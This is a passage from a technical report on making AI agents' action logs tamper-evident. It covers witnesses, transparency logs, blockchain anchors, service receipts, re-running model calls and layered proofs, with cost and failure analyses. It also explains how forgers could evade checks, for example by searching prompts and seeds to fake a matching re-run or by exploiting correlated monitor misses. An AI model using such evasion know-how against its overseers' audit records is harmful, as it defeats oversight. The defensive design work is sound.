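
A group therefore needs seven machines to tolerate two dishonest ones. Chun and colleagues designed an attested append-only memory that prevents a machine from giving two answers about the same position in its log. Any two quorums then need to share only one member, honest or not, so n − 2f ≥ 1 and the group needs only 2f + 1 machines, or five in this case. Zhang puts the overhead of adding this memory to the agreement protocol PBFT at about 4%.

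### Witnesses and the overlap rule

Equivocation is dangerous because each victim sees a log that passes every check. Valsorda's example is a keyserver (a directory of encryption keys), which could give false keys to a few chosen people with little chance of detection.

The auditor and the customer could catch an operator who showed the deletion to only one of them by comparing the log heads they received, a practice known as gossip. If neither log extends the other, the operator's signatures prove the deception. However, Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues noted in *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) that almost nobody had deployed a gossip protocol, and blamed designs that required changes to internet infrastructure, communication between many participants, or a blockchain.

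Their alternative relies on a small group of witnesses that don't need to talk to one another:

1. The log sends each witness its new head, with the log's size, the time and a signature.
2. The witness replies with the latest head it has stored.
3. The log returns a consistency proof that the new head extends the stored one.
4. The witness checks the proof and stores the new head. If the proof fails, it can send both heads to an auditor as evidence.
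5. A client, such as the auditor or the customer, asks the witnesses for signed heads and accepts one only if at least k of the n witnesses have signed it.

The right value of k follows from counting signatures. Two conflicting heads with k signatures each have 2k in total, but there are only n witnesses, so at least 2k − n of them must have signed both. An honest witness would refuse to sign both, so the fork fails if 2k − n is greater than the number of dishonest witnesses.

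With seven witnesses and a threshold of five, any two groups that meet the threshold share at least 2 × 5 − 7 = 3 witnesses. Suppose two witnesses are dishonest and sign anything. If the operator gets three honest witnesses to sign the log with the deletion, that log has five signatures. The other log can then get only four, from the two remaining honest witnesses and the two dishonest ones, so it falls short of the threshold.

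| Signatures required from 7 witnesses | Smallest overlap | Dishonest witnesses that still can't create a fork | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

A threshold of five tolerates two dishonest witnesses or two offline ones, but not always both at once. If the two dishonest witnesses refuse to sign, the log can make progress only when all five honest ones are online. The formula from Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore gives a minimum uptime of 100%. Adding witnesses lowers this requirement. With 17 witnesses, two of them dishonest, a threshold of ten prevents forks, and the formula gives a minimum uptime of about 71%.

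Meiklejohn and colleagues simulated the protocol on one computer with a 100-millisecond delay on every message. With settings modelled on website certificates, a new head reached enough witnesses in 0.48 seconds. In their harshest setting, where a quarter of the witnesses were dishonest and the honest ones were online only 90% of the time, it took 3.1 seconds because the log often had to retry. Both times are short for a recorder that closes an epoch every 100 seconds.

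In a newer protocol, *tlog witness*, the log usually collects the signatures and attaches them to the head, so an auditor can check a proof offline. The software and some of the machines already exist. transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* describes ArmoredWitness, a small open-source device that volunteers around the world can install. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a working witness that updates its list of logs every 15 minutes, but it is a test server, and its operators warn that it is likely to encounter bugs. A company that wants to rely on witnesses in a lawsuit should look for ones that promise a more dependable service.

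Witnesses never need to see the log's entries. But when Meiklejohn and colleagues prove that clients share one view of the log, they assume an honest mirror, a participant that keeps a full copy of the entries. Witnesses therefore complement copies rather than replace them.

### What Certificate Transparency has shown

Certificate Transparency has used public logs on a large scale for years. Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates, and hundreds of organisations called certificate authorities issue tens of millions of them a day. If an authority gives a site's certificate to an impostor, the impostor may be able to read the site's traffic.

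*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) describes how the logs help to expose this. The authority usually submits a preliminary certificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, typically within 24 hours, and the authority includes these promises in the final certificate. Monitors download the logs and alert website owners to certificates in their names. Rogue certificates found in the logs helped to build the case against Symantec, the authority that issued them.

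Chrome, Firefox and Safari each trust only seven or eight log operators. For each certificate, they require promises from two logs, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days, and at least two of the logs must have different operators. If one log hides a certificate, monitors can still find it by reading an honest log that contains it. Using several logs also keeps a certificate on public record if one log fails.

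But no major browser checks that the logs contain the certificates they have promised to add. Querying a log about a certificate would take time and reveal which site the user was visiting. Chrome instead lets users opt in to sending Google a random selection of the promises they encounter, and Google checks that the logs contain those certificates.

Treitz and Künnemann used the protocol checker Tamarin to work out whom this system can hold responsible. If the logs are honest, the system can identify the authority behind a false certificate, but a dishonest log can hide the certificate from the monitor, and then nobody is held responsible. Chrome's auditing removes the need for an honest log, at least for users who take part. Gossip doesn't, because comparing log heads can't expose a certificate that the log promised to add and then left out of every version.

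The keeper of an agent's log could likewise return a signed promise for each entry. Anyone with the promise for entry 4,217 could then prove that the log had later omitted that entry. This would also protect entries whose epoch had not yet closed, provided the promises had already been sent off the host.

Somebody also has to read the entries. A monitor can recognise a false certificate only because the website's owner knows which certificates are genuine. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often check that a log is behaving correctly but forget to look for malicious entries. In an agent's log, the manager named in an approval is best able to spot that it is false, so the company could send managers a list of the approvals recorded under their names.

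### Choosing an anchor

Several kinds of outside party can receive the log heads, and Bindschaedler and colleagues compare them mainly by whom an auditor would have to trust.

| Anchor | How it works | Whom or what the auditor must trust | What the parties must agree on beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | The operator signs each log head and delivers it to others | Whoever holds the signing key | Whose key counts |
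| Timestamping authority | An outside service signs the head together with the time | The authority | Which authority to use |
| Transparency log | A public log adds the head as an entry | The log's operator | Which log to use |
| Public blockchain | Many computers add the head to a shared ledger | That the blockchain keeps running and its history stays final | No intermediary |

A signed digest needs the fewest resources but is the weakest option in a dispute with the operator, who can sign a second version of the log at any time. It protects the other parties only if they received the first version and kept it. Witnesses make a transparency log stronger because the log's operator can't show two versions unless enough witnesses collude. Brömme adds that a log run within the operator's own organisation may reveal tampering, but the auditor still has to trust the operator.

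All four show that a log head existed by a certain time, but they don't show when the action happened, because its entry may have been on the host for some time before then.

A public blockchain uses a consensus protocol to make the participating computers agree on one history, so clients don't need to gossip, as Hicks points out. The blockchain's other users also give people a reason to maintain it. But the people who add transactions care about their fees, so log heads may appear late or out of order.

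Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work needed to anchor one epoch root on a test network, using 100 transactions. The average was 91,800 units of gas, the measure by which Ethereum charges for computation. They then assumed a price of 30 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) and $2,500 per ether:

91,800 × 0.00000003 × $2,500 = $6.885 per anchor.

A second-layer chain processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum in bulk. For this they assumed a price 3,000 times lower, at 0.01 gwei. The table shows the resulting cost of anchoring 100,000 entries, which an agent making one call a second would produce in about 28 hours.

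| Entries per epoch | Time covered by an epoch | Number of anchors | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a second-layer chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | 2,000 | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 500 seconds | 200 | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 seconds | 100 | $688.50 | $0.23 |

The database agent's epochs of 100 entries would cost about $2 a day on the second-layer chain and almost $6,000 a day on Ethereum itself. Both figures depend on fees that change constantly. At the second-layer price, the company could afford epochs of ten entries, which would cut the exposure window to about ten seconds. However, many second-layer chains depend on a single computer to put transactions in order. If that computer fails or rejects a transaction, the company has to submit the log head through Ethereum, which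 takes longer and leaves entries exposed in the meantime.

More fundamentally, the blockchain preserves the commitment but not the payload. If the company loses entry 4,217 or refuses to hand it over, nobody can show from the anchor alone that the agent deleted a table. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the parties need a separate agreement about who stores the evidence and when they must disclose it.

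If the parties are negotiating that agreement anyway, they can choose a log or timestamping authority at the same time. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that this may be cheaper and simpler, and that write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits. They didn't test these alternatives against the blockchain. Their argument for a blockchain is strongest when two organisations had no reason to choose an intermediary before the dispute, such as when one company's agent hired another's for a single job.

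Even then, the auditor has to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder. Otherwise a dishonest operator could anchor two histories from two accounts and reveal only the convenient one. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the operator publish the account in a signed statement, and they treat the earlier of two conflicting anchors from that account as valid. The other parties need to receive that statement before anything goes wrong.

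An operator can also delay an anchor while rewriting the latest entries, so someone outside should know the schedule and investigate if a log head is late. This works best if the recorder sends a head even when the agent has been idle.

### Records kept by the receiving service

The service that receives an agent's command often keeps its own log, which the auditor can compare with the recorder's. The database server, for instance, may have logged the deletion of the customer table. If only the server logged the deletion, the recorder missed or omitted it. If only the recorder logged it, the entry may be false, the command may never have arrived, or the server may have lost its record. If both logged a command under the same number but the text differs, at least one entry is wrong, and the auditor knows which command to investigate.

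The comparison is easier if the gateway attaches a unique number to each call and both sides record it. Timestamps alone are unreliable for matching records when the clocks disagree or the agent repeats a query.

The same approach works for documents. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes using trusted hardware to sign a record of each AI evaluation. The record includes a hash of the application, which an auditor checks against the original file in the funding agency's submission system. This check can reveal that the AI evaluated a different file from the one the applicant submitted, which the signature alone would not show.

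A second log is independent only if different people control it. If the company runs its own database, an administrator may be able to edit both logs. A hosted database's log is better evidence, although the hosting company might keep it for only a few weeks or refuse to share it with the auditor.

### Signed receipts

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which each service signs a receipt for every call it handles. The receipt gives the agent's side evidence of the call even if the service doesn't keep its log. Neither the agent nor its operator has the signing key, so they can't forge a receipt.

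The receipt is for the agent's owner, the person or organisation the agent acts for. When the agent calls a service, it presents an authorisation token that contains the owner's public encryption key. The issuer has signed the token, so the agent can't substitute another key. The service carries out or refuses the request, then creates a receipt with the result, the time and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs it and posts it to a public log. The owner later searches the log for a hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

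For entry 4,217, the receipt would contain a hash of the command that the database received. If the recorder logged the command as a routine backup check, the hashes wouldn't match. A receipt with no matching entry would reveal an omission. But the database never received the manager's approval, so its receipt can't confirm that part of the entry.

In Figuera's tests on a laptop, a service took about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and the owner took about 0.28 milliseconds to check one. Each receipt was 467 bytes, whatever the size of the command. The tests used a simulated log on the same machine, so they don't include the time needed to send a receipt over the internet, which a service could do after answering the agent.

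Sello sensibly dates receipts by when the public log added them, because a thief who has a service's key can write any date on a false receipt. The owner rejects any receipt that the log added after the service cancelled the key, but false receipts that the thief publishes before the cancellation still pass.

A log operator could also withhold receipts from the owner, for example by returning only ten when twenty match. The owner can avoid this by downloading the whole log or asking services to publish in several logs. An agent that acts through a service outside the scheme leaves no receipt, and a service that colludes with the operator can sign a false one.

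The main obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero. Services have to do work that benefits the agents' owners instead of themselves. Large customers could change this by requiring receipts in their contracts. Figuera also compares Sello with seven other receipt systems and marks all seven as lacking receipts signed by the service. This seems unfair to Signet, since Figuera also writes that Signet's tool servers sign their responses with their own keys.

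Some systems use "receipt" for something much weaker. In Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent signs a receipt for each tool call with a key that the model can't access. This exposes a model that claims to have made a call it never made, but it doesn't protect against the operator, who controls the software and its key.

### Re-running model calls

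An auditor can also test part of an entry by rerunning the model. A language model calculates a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software then picks one, usually using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. In principle, the same model, prompt and seed should always produce the same text.

Suppose a log entry records that the model proposed deleting the customer table, but the model proposes a harmless query when it is re-run. Other software may have changed the request, or someone may have edited the log to blame the model. The re-run can't show whether a manager approved the deletion or whether the database carried it out.

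Honest re-runs often produce different outputs. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware, the software and the batch (the group of requests that a server processes together). A tiny difference can change one token and then everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, produced 80 different outputs.

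Their own method tolerates small differences. The auditor gives the model the prompt and the recorded output together, so an early difference can't affect the later tokens. This is also faster than generating the text again, by a factor of 3 to 10 according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. At each position, the auditor adds the random numbers from the original seed to the model's scores and calculates

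gap = highest total − total for the recorded token.

The gap is zero if the recorded token is the one the auditor would have picked. A small gap suggests a rounding difference, while a large one suggests that the token came from somewhere else.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. With 300 tokens of output, the method could almost perfectly identify a model compressed to 4-bit precision. It worked less well when the provider and the auditor used different hardware. For one of the three models tested, its standard score couldn't reliably detect a small change in the randomness setting.

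Karvonen and colleagues tried to detect providers running the wrong model or settings. They didn't test edited log entries, and a single command gives the auditor much less text to work with. If each token independently had a 98% chance of matching, about a third of genuine 20-token commands would contain at least one mismatch. An auditor should consider how large each mismatch is and not treat every one as a forgery.

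An auditor can reproduce a model's output exactly if the log contains enough detail. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got bit-identical results after fixing the processor type, the model's exact weights, the software versions, the division of work between processors, and the batch size. Of these, only the batch size normally changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. To repeat the choice of tokens, the auditor also needs the seed and the other sampling settings.

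Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia processor on an ordinary CPU, so an auditor doesn't need the same hardware. In one test, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. The full emulation has been tried on a small model. Exact repetition is impossible with some software for compressed models, because it adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

Another approach is to make the results independent of the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical outputs from an 8-billion-parameter model in 2025, at an overhead of about 61.5%, which another team later cut to about 34%. Cankaya puts the loss of throughput at only about 20%, so the overhead seems to depend heavily on how one measures it. *CoRun* (2026) found that the special routines used for this approach made three common operations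 2.1 to 5.6 times slower, and it achieves the same result by controlling how the server groups requests. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead in a large commercial model.

A provider may not need repeatable results for every request. *LLM-42* (2026) enforces them only for requests that need them, such as those subject to an audit. The company could then accept the extra overhead for agents that can change live data, but it would have to decide which requests need repeatable results before making the call.

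Reproducing results on different hardware remains difficult. *BlockLock* (2026) guarantees identical results regardless of which other requests share the batch, but only within one fixed installation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results across three generations of Nvidia processors for the model's linear layers, which do much of its arithmetic. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports no known equivalent for image generators that had been evaluated.

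Auditors can save work by re-running a random sample. If a fraction p of the records are false, the chance of finding at least one in k re-runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one record in every thousand is false, 3,200 random re-runs have a 96% chance of including at least one false record. Random re-runs are good for catching widespread cheating but poor for finding a single forged entry. If one entry out of 5,250 were false, 500 random re-runs would have less than a 10% chance of including it. After an accident, the auditor should re-run the disputed entries first.

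The operator must commit to the records before it learns which ones the auditor will choose, or it could prepare honest records for those alone. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies this rule to outsourced model training by having the provider commit to its records before the auditor picks which steps to repeat. *IMMACULATE* (2026) similarly has the provider of ordinary model calls commit to the model in advance and to the scores behind each answer when it returns that answer, which requires storing about a kilobyte per token. Auditors pose as ordinary customers and reveal themselves only after receiving an answer.

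A forger who can run the model can get around the test by trying different prompts and seeds until the model proposes deleting the table, then recording that prompt and output together. The re-run will match. To expose the forgery, the auditor needs an earlier commitment to the real prompt or a separate copy of what went into it, such as the original support ticket.

Many agents also use models whose weights are secret, so only the provider can repeat the call. The provider can be a useful source if it is independent of the agent's operator, especially if it kept its own record of the request. To repeat an old call, it would also need to have kept the model and the software that ran it.

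## Combining the three layers

A company that combines the gateway, the attested recorder, the commitments and the outside parties has to decide what order they act in and what happens when one fails. Suppose the gateway and the recorder run in their own confidential virtual machine, separate from the agent's host, and only the gateway has the database password. Seven independent witnesses sign the log heads, and two other organisations keep encrypted copies of the payloads.

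### The write path

Every tool call then goes through seven steps.

| Step | Does the agent wait? | What happens if the step is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The gateway receives the call and checks it against the policy | Yes | The call doesn't run |
| 2. The attested recorder writes the intent record to storage | Yes | The gateway refuses the call |
| 3. The gateway sends the command to the database | Yes | The recorder writes a timeout as the result |
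| 4. The recorder writes the result, and the gateway passes it to the agent | Yes | The gateway withholds the result and refuses further calls |
| 5. The recorder seals the epoch after 100 entries | No | The agent continues, with a longer exposure window |
| 6. Witnesses sign the log head | Only for high-risk calls | The agent continues up to a limit, with a longer exposure window |
| 7. Payload copies go to the outside organisations | Only for high-risk calls | The agent continues up to a limit, with more payloads in one place |

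The agent waits in step 2 because a log that has lost its newest entries still passes every check. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested the effect of this wait using Oathpost, Shaw's system that decides whether an agent's call may run and saves each decision to a hash chain in a database before answering. If Oathpost can't save the decision, it returns an error. While a test program sent requests, Shaw used 13 kinds of fault to crash, freeze, slow down or disconnect Oathpost and the services it depends on. The chain contained all 125,112 decisions that the test program received. Shaw then set the database to confirm each write before it reached the disk, and crashed the database in five runs. Seven decisions that the test program had already received were missing, but every chain still passed its checks.

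Shaw ran everything on one laptop, didn't test a power cut, and built both Oathpost and the program that looked for missing decisions. But the seven lost decisions show that the program could detect a loss, which makes the clean result more believable.

The faults also left records of decisions that arrived late or not at all. Oathpost recorded 287 requests that never got an answer, and it answered another 4,548 after the two-second limit, when a real client would have given up. Because of such entries, the recorder also needs the result record in step 4. Lost answers also lead to retries, and Shaw's reading of the code suggests that a retry could sometimes add a second record of the same call. The gateway can prevent this by giving every retry the same number and checking for that number in the transaction that writes the entry.

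The gateway withholds the result until the recorder has written it to the log, so the agent can't act on an unlogged result. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a similar rule, under which the log must contain the proposal and the verdict before the step runs or its effect goes any further. Janus can enforce this at a gateway, but when a program uses its software library, enforcement depends on the program's cooperation. Omega, the platform by Bodea and colleagues, doesn't offer this guarantee because it writes its log in batches.

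Waiting for storage takes much longer than the cryptography. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, found that a signed record took a median of 0.14 milliseconds without waiting for the disk. With the wait, it took about 4 milliseconds for one worker and 16 for four, because the workers had to take turns. Two records per call would add about 8 milliseconds for the database agent, or 0.8% of the one second between its calls.

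A company with many agents would reach a limit sooner. Beshane's log accepted about 240 durable records a second, no matter how many workers wrote to it, and one of Shaw's chains accepted about 77. At two records per call, that chain could serve 38 agents that each make one call a second. Giving each agent its own log avoids most of the waiting. When Shaw divided the load among four chains, the system completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as with one chain.

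The cloud provider supplies the virtual machine's disk, so a dishonest provider can confirm a write and then discard it. Beshane trusts the storage and doesn't try to detect a return to an older valid state. For a command like deleting the customer table, the gateway can avoid relying on the provider's disk. The recorder seals the epoch early, with the intent record as its last entry, sends the payload to the copy holders, and waits for five witnesses to sign. Sealing 100 records took Beshane's program about a tenth of a millisecond, and the witnesses in the simulation by Meiklejohn and colleagues took about half a second.

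### Stopping the agent or letting it continue

If the gateway or the recorder fails, the agent has to stop, because nothing else would record its actions. It is harder to decide whether the agent should stop when the witnesses or copy holders are unreachable. Bindschaedler and colleagues let it keep running and resume anchoring its log when the connection returns. Under that policy, an hour's outage would leave 3,600 more of the database agent's entries exposed.

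Letting the agent continue indefinitely would allow an intruder who can block the network to extend the exposure window at will. Always stopping the agent would allow the same intruder to shut it down, and a fault at a witness could also do so. A sensible compromise is to set limits in advance according to risk. After five minutes without a witnessed log head, for example, the gateway could refuse commands that delete data, change permissions or make payments. After an hour, it could refuse everything.

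According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, Vault, the company's software for storing passwords and keys, tries to send each audit entry to every logging destination, but a request can succeed even if only one destination logs the entry. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* warns that requests don't complete if a destination hangs, for example because of a network outage. Requiring only one destination to log an entry keeps the service running, but it can leave only one copy of that entry. HashiCorp therefore tells auditors to combine the logs from all destinations.

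Oathpost lets the company choose whether each of an agent's roles fails closed or open. In a fail-closed role, the agent's software refuses any call that gets no decision. In a fail-open role, the software lets the call run and saves a gap marker, a note that the call had no decision. Shaw tested 17,810 calls under normal conditions and three kinds of crash. No call in a fail-closed role ran without a recorded approval, and every call that ran in a fail-open role left a decision or a gap marker. However, 65 calls left both, because the software timed out just before Oathpost recorded its decision. Oathpost fails open by default, so a company that wants a decision on record before every action has to change the setting.

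The recorder should also log each outage of the witnesses. When the witnesses return, they sign a head that covers the backlog, and the head's date shows that outsiders received those entries late. An auditor can then treat the 3,600 entries with more caution than the rest.

### Which layers protect which property

The layers protect some properties of the log much better than others. In the table, freshness means that an auditor receives the latest version of the log.

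| Property | Cryptographic commitments | Trusted hardware | Outside parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged history | Forward-secure tags reveal edits | The recorder won't sign a rewritten log | Witnesses have earlier heads |
| Order | Hashes fix each entry's position | The recorder numbers entries as they arrive | Witnesses have earlier heads |
| One history for everyone | No protection alone | A counter prevents two heads with the same number | Honest witnesses won't sign both histories |
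| Freshness | No protection, since old heads remain valid | A counter shows the latest number | Witnesses have the latest head |
| Completeness | Numbering reveals removed entries only | The gateway releases the database password to nobody | Firewall logs, database logs and receipts reveal missing actions |
| Truth of entries | A manager's signature can confirm an approval | The recorder copies its input correctly, true or false | Receipts and witnesses to the event can contradict an entry |
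| Recoverable content | Hashes identify a genuine copy | No protection | Organisations keep payloads and keys |

The three layers can separately protect past entries from being changed. An intruder who rewrites entry 4,217 would need an old key to forge its forward-secure tag, the recorder's key to sign the new log, and the help of several witnesses. The tags count as separate protection because an auditor with the first key can check them without the witnesses. An ordinary hash, by contrast, counts as one safeguard together with the witness who keeps it.

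Completeness and truth have fewer safeguards in practice. The company in the example runs its own database, so its administrators could change the database's log as well. If the database issues no receipts and managers don't sign their approvals, the only evidence of an approval is the recorder's own entry.

If another company ran the database, its log or the signed receipts that Figuera proposes would add a second safeguard against missing or altered commands.

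### What survives the break-in

In the original example, the recorder was an ordinary program on the agent's host, and an intruder took over the host just after entry 5,250. The outcome for each entry depends on when it was written.

An auditor can detect any change to entries 1 to 5,200, because outside parties hold the roots of all 52 epochs. If the payload copies have already left the host, the auditor can also restore any entries the intruder deletes.

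Entries 5,201 to 5,250 are exposed because nobody outside holds a root that covers them. Forward-secure tags would reveal a forgery, and an aggregate tag would reveal a deletion, but neither can restore a lost entry.

The entries after 5,250 are unproven because the intruder controls the program that writes them. An auditor would need the database's log or another independent source to confirm them.

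Moving the recorder into its own confidential virtual machine better protects the last two groups of entries. An intruder on the agent's host can't reach the 50 waiting entries, and the recorder continues to log every command that passes through the gateway. An auditor can rely on these later entries as a record of what the gateway received, but can't tell from them whether the agent or the intruder sent a command, since both use the same host, or whether the intruder found another way into the database. The cloud provider could still destroy the 50 entries by deleting the virtual machine.

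### How many entries to put in an epoch

Smaller epochs expose fewer entries but need more anchors. The table assumes an agent that makes 86,400 calls a day and a price of about $0.0023 per anchor, the second-layer blockchain price from the test by Bindschaedler and colleagues.

| Entries per epoch | Exposed by a break-in after entry 5,250 | Exposed on average by a break-in at a random time | Cost per day |
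|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4.5 | $19.83 |
| 50 | 0 | 24.5 | $3.97 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.5 | $1.98 |
| 500 | 250 | 249.5 | $0.40 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 499.5 | $0.20 |

The zeros are luck, because entry 5,250 happens to complete an epoch of 10 or 50. The average is a better basis for a decision. If the agent makes A calls a day, an anchor costs c, the chance of a break-in on any day is q, and each exposed entry would cost the company v, the expected daily cost of epochs with n entries is about

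A × c / n + q × v × n / 2.

The first part falls as epochs get larger, and the second part rises. Their sum is lowest when

n = √(2 × A × c / (q × v)).

Suppose the company expects a 2% chance of a break-in each year and values each exposed entry at $1,000. The best epoch size is then about 85 entries. At the Ethereum price, which is 3,000 times as high, the best size is about 4,660 entries, and the first entry in each epoch would wait 78 minutes.

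The formula assumes that break-ins happen at random times, but an intruder who knows the schedule would strike just before an epoch closes. This timing doubles the expected exposure and lowers the best epoch size from 85 to about 60. The formula also gives every entry the same value, although the last few before a break-in are the most likely to show how it happened. Sealing the epoch early for high-risk calls protects those entries better than making every epoch slightly smaller.

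### When the layers share a weakness

Three independent layers that each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year all fail together about once in 8,000 years. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all three. Reliability engineers use a measure called the beta factor for this, the chance that a common cause affects the other layers too, as Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, explains. With a beta factor of 0.1, the chance of losing all three is about

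0.1 × 0.05 + (0.9 × 0.05)³ = 0.005 + 0.00009 = 0.0051,

or once in 200 years. The shared cause accounts for almost all of it. A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared cause would disable that one too. For the shared cause to be no more likely than three separate failures, it would have to account for at most one failure in 400.

The figure of a tenth is an assumption, and the real share could be much higher for similar layers. Yang tested checks that decide whether an agent's action may go ahead. Two language models each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked, and both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The errors of a language model and a fixed set of rules were close to independent, which supports using layers of different kinds. However, Yang's test had no attacker who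 adapted to the checks, and an attacker would look for a weakness the layers share.

The most likely shared weakness in a layered log is a single cloud account that runs the recorder, hosts the witnesses and stores the copies. Spreading these across several clouds leaves the same risk if one administrator controls them all or one system installs updates everywhere at once. If the witnesses keep their keys in the same make of processor as the recorder, a single flaw could expose the keys of both.

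A common code base is easier to overlook. If the recorder, the witnesses and the auditor use the same library to check proofs, a bug in it could make all of them accept the same false proof. Separately written programs may also share mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. The company should still choose different software where it can, but it shouldn't treat two programs as independent just because different people wrote them.

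The figure of 1 in 8,000 also applies only to properties that all three layers protect. Only the hardware counter and the witnesses ensure that everyone sees the same history, so the chance of losing that property is 1 in 400 even if failures are independent. If only the recorder ensures that a logged approval is true, the chance of losing that protection is at least 1 in 20, before counting false approvals that reach a working recorder.

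### Requiring every proof

The layers multiply an attacker's difficulties only if the verifier, the person or program that checks the log, requires a valid proof from each one. Suppose the verifier accepts a log with a valid hardware signature, enough witness signatures or correct forward-secure tags. The attacker then needs to defeat only the weakest of the three. With three independent 5% chances, the probability that at least one layer fails is

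1 − 0.95³ = 0.143,

or about 1 in 7. Adding a layer under this rule makes forgery easier, because it gives the attacker another way in.

| Proofs that the verifier requires | Chance that an attacker can satisfy the rule |
|---|---|
| Any one of three | About 1 in 7 |
| Any two of three | About 1 in 138 |
| All three | 1 in 8,000 |

Vault's rule that an entry needs to reach only one destination works well for writing logs, because the service keeps running when another destination fails. An auditor checking the logs should not rely on just one destination, because the operator could supply the log it managed to edit.

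An auditor who requires every proof will sometimes doubt an honest log. If each proof is missing 1% of the time for innocent reasons, about 3% of honest logs will lack at least one. The auditor shouldn't accept "the witnesses were offline" without checking, since an attacker who can't forge the witnesses' signatures would give the same excuse. The auditor can ask the witnesses for their own record of the outage and check that the next head they signed covers the gap. Until then, the auditor should treat the affected entries as unproven instead of rejecting the whole log.

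The parties also have to agree before a dispute on which proofs are required, or each will argue for the ones that favor it. *Hearsay* (2026), which examines the records kept by software that runs agents, sets a useful minimum. It counts a record as independently checkable only if an outsider can compare it with something the software didn't write, such as a second party's log or an outside anchor.

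### Aquareum, a ledger with two required proofs

Homoliak and Szalachowski (2020) built *Aquareum*, a ledger that requires proofs from two layers. A single operator, who may be dishonest, runs the ledger. An Intel SGX enclave processes the transactions, and a smart contract (a program on the Ethereum blockchain) stores the current root of the ledger's tree.

To add a batch of transactions, the operator sends it to the enclave with the part of the tree needed to extend the ledger. The enclave checks that this part matches the last root it holds, executes the transactions and calculates the new root. It then signs the root last published on the blockchain and the new root as a pair. The operator sends the pair to the contract, which accepts it only if the signature is valid and the first root matches the one the contract currently stores. If the operator tries to publish two different continuations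 of the same root, the contract rejects whichever arrives second, even though its signature is valid.

Clients can also expose an operator who ignores their requests. A client encrypts the ignored request for the enclave and posts it through the contract. The operator can clear it only by publishing a signed answer from the enclave, so an unanswered request remains on the blockchain as evidence. With an agent's log, for example, a database service could use the same method if the recorder refused to include its receipt.

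Each contract update used about 33,000 units of gas, roughly a third of what Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for their anchor. Aquareum's contract replaces one stored root, while theirs adds a new record for each epoch. At May 2020 prices, updating every five minutes cost $305 a month and updating every minute cost $1,525. Between updates, clients have only a signed promise from the enclave. After each update, they have to wait until the blockchain's history is final, which Homoliak and Szalachowski put at about three minutes for Ethereum.

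The contract checks that a new root follows the current one, but only the enclave checks that the new tree contains everything in the old tree. Someone who stole the enclave's key could therefore publish the root of a rewritten ledger, and the contract would accept it. Clients who had kept an older root could detect the change by asking for a consistency proof. Witnesses guard against this attack by checking the consistency proof themselves before signing. Homoliak and Szalachowski assume that the trusted hardware is secure, but acknowledge that researchers have found attacks on SGX.

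The operator also holds the ledger's full contents, so if it loses or destroys them, only the root remains on the blockchain. If the enclave's hardware fails permanently, only the operator can register a replacement with the contract. Clients have to check the new enclave's attestation themselves, and those who don't could trust a key that the operator keeps on an ordinary computer.

Aquareum's enclave carries out the transactions it records, an advantage that an agent's log lacks. A payment in the ledger takes place when the enclave updates the balances, so the entry and the event can't disagree. The follow-up work in *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) also deals with payments, specifically transfers between central banks' digital currencies. The customer table, however, is in a database outside the enclave. An enclave could prove that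 the gateway sent the deletion command and that a reply came back, but not that the database deleted the table.

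## When the trusted hardware is broken

Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least seven attacks on the AMD and Intel processors that run confidential virtual machines. Some require a few minutes of physical access to the server, while others require only control of the cloud provider's software. A company that keeps its recorder on such a processor needs to know who could carry out each attack, and whether the attacker could read the recorder's memory, change it, or pass off a different program as the recorder.

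### Attacks on the memory modules

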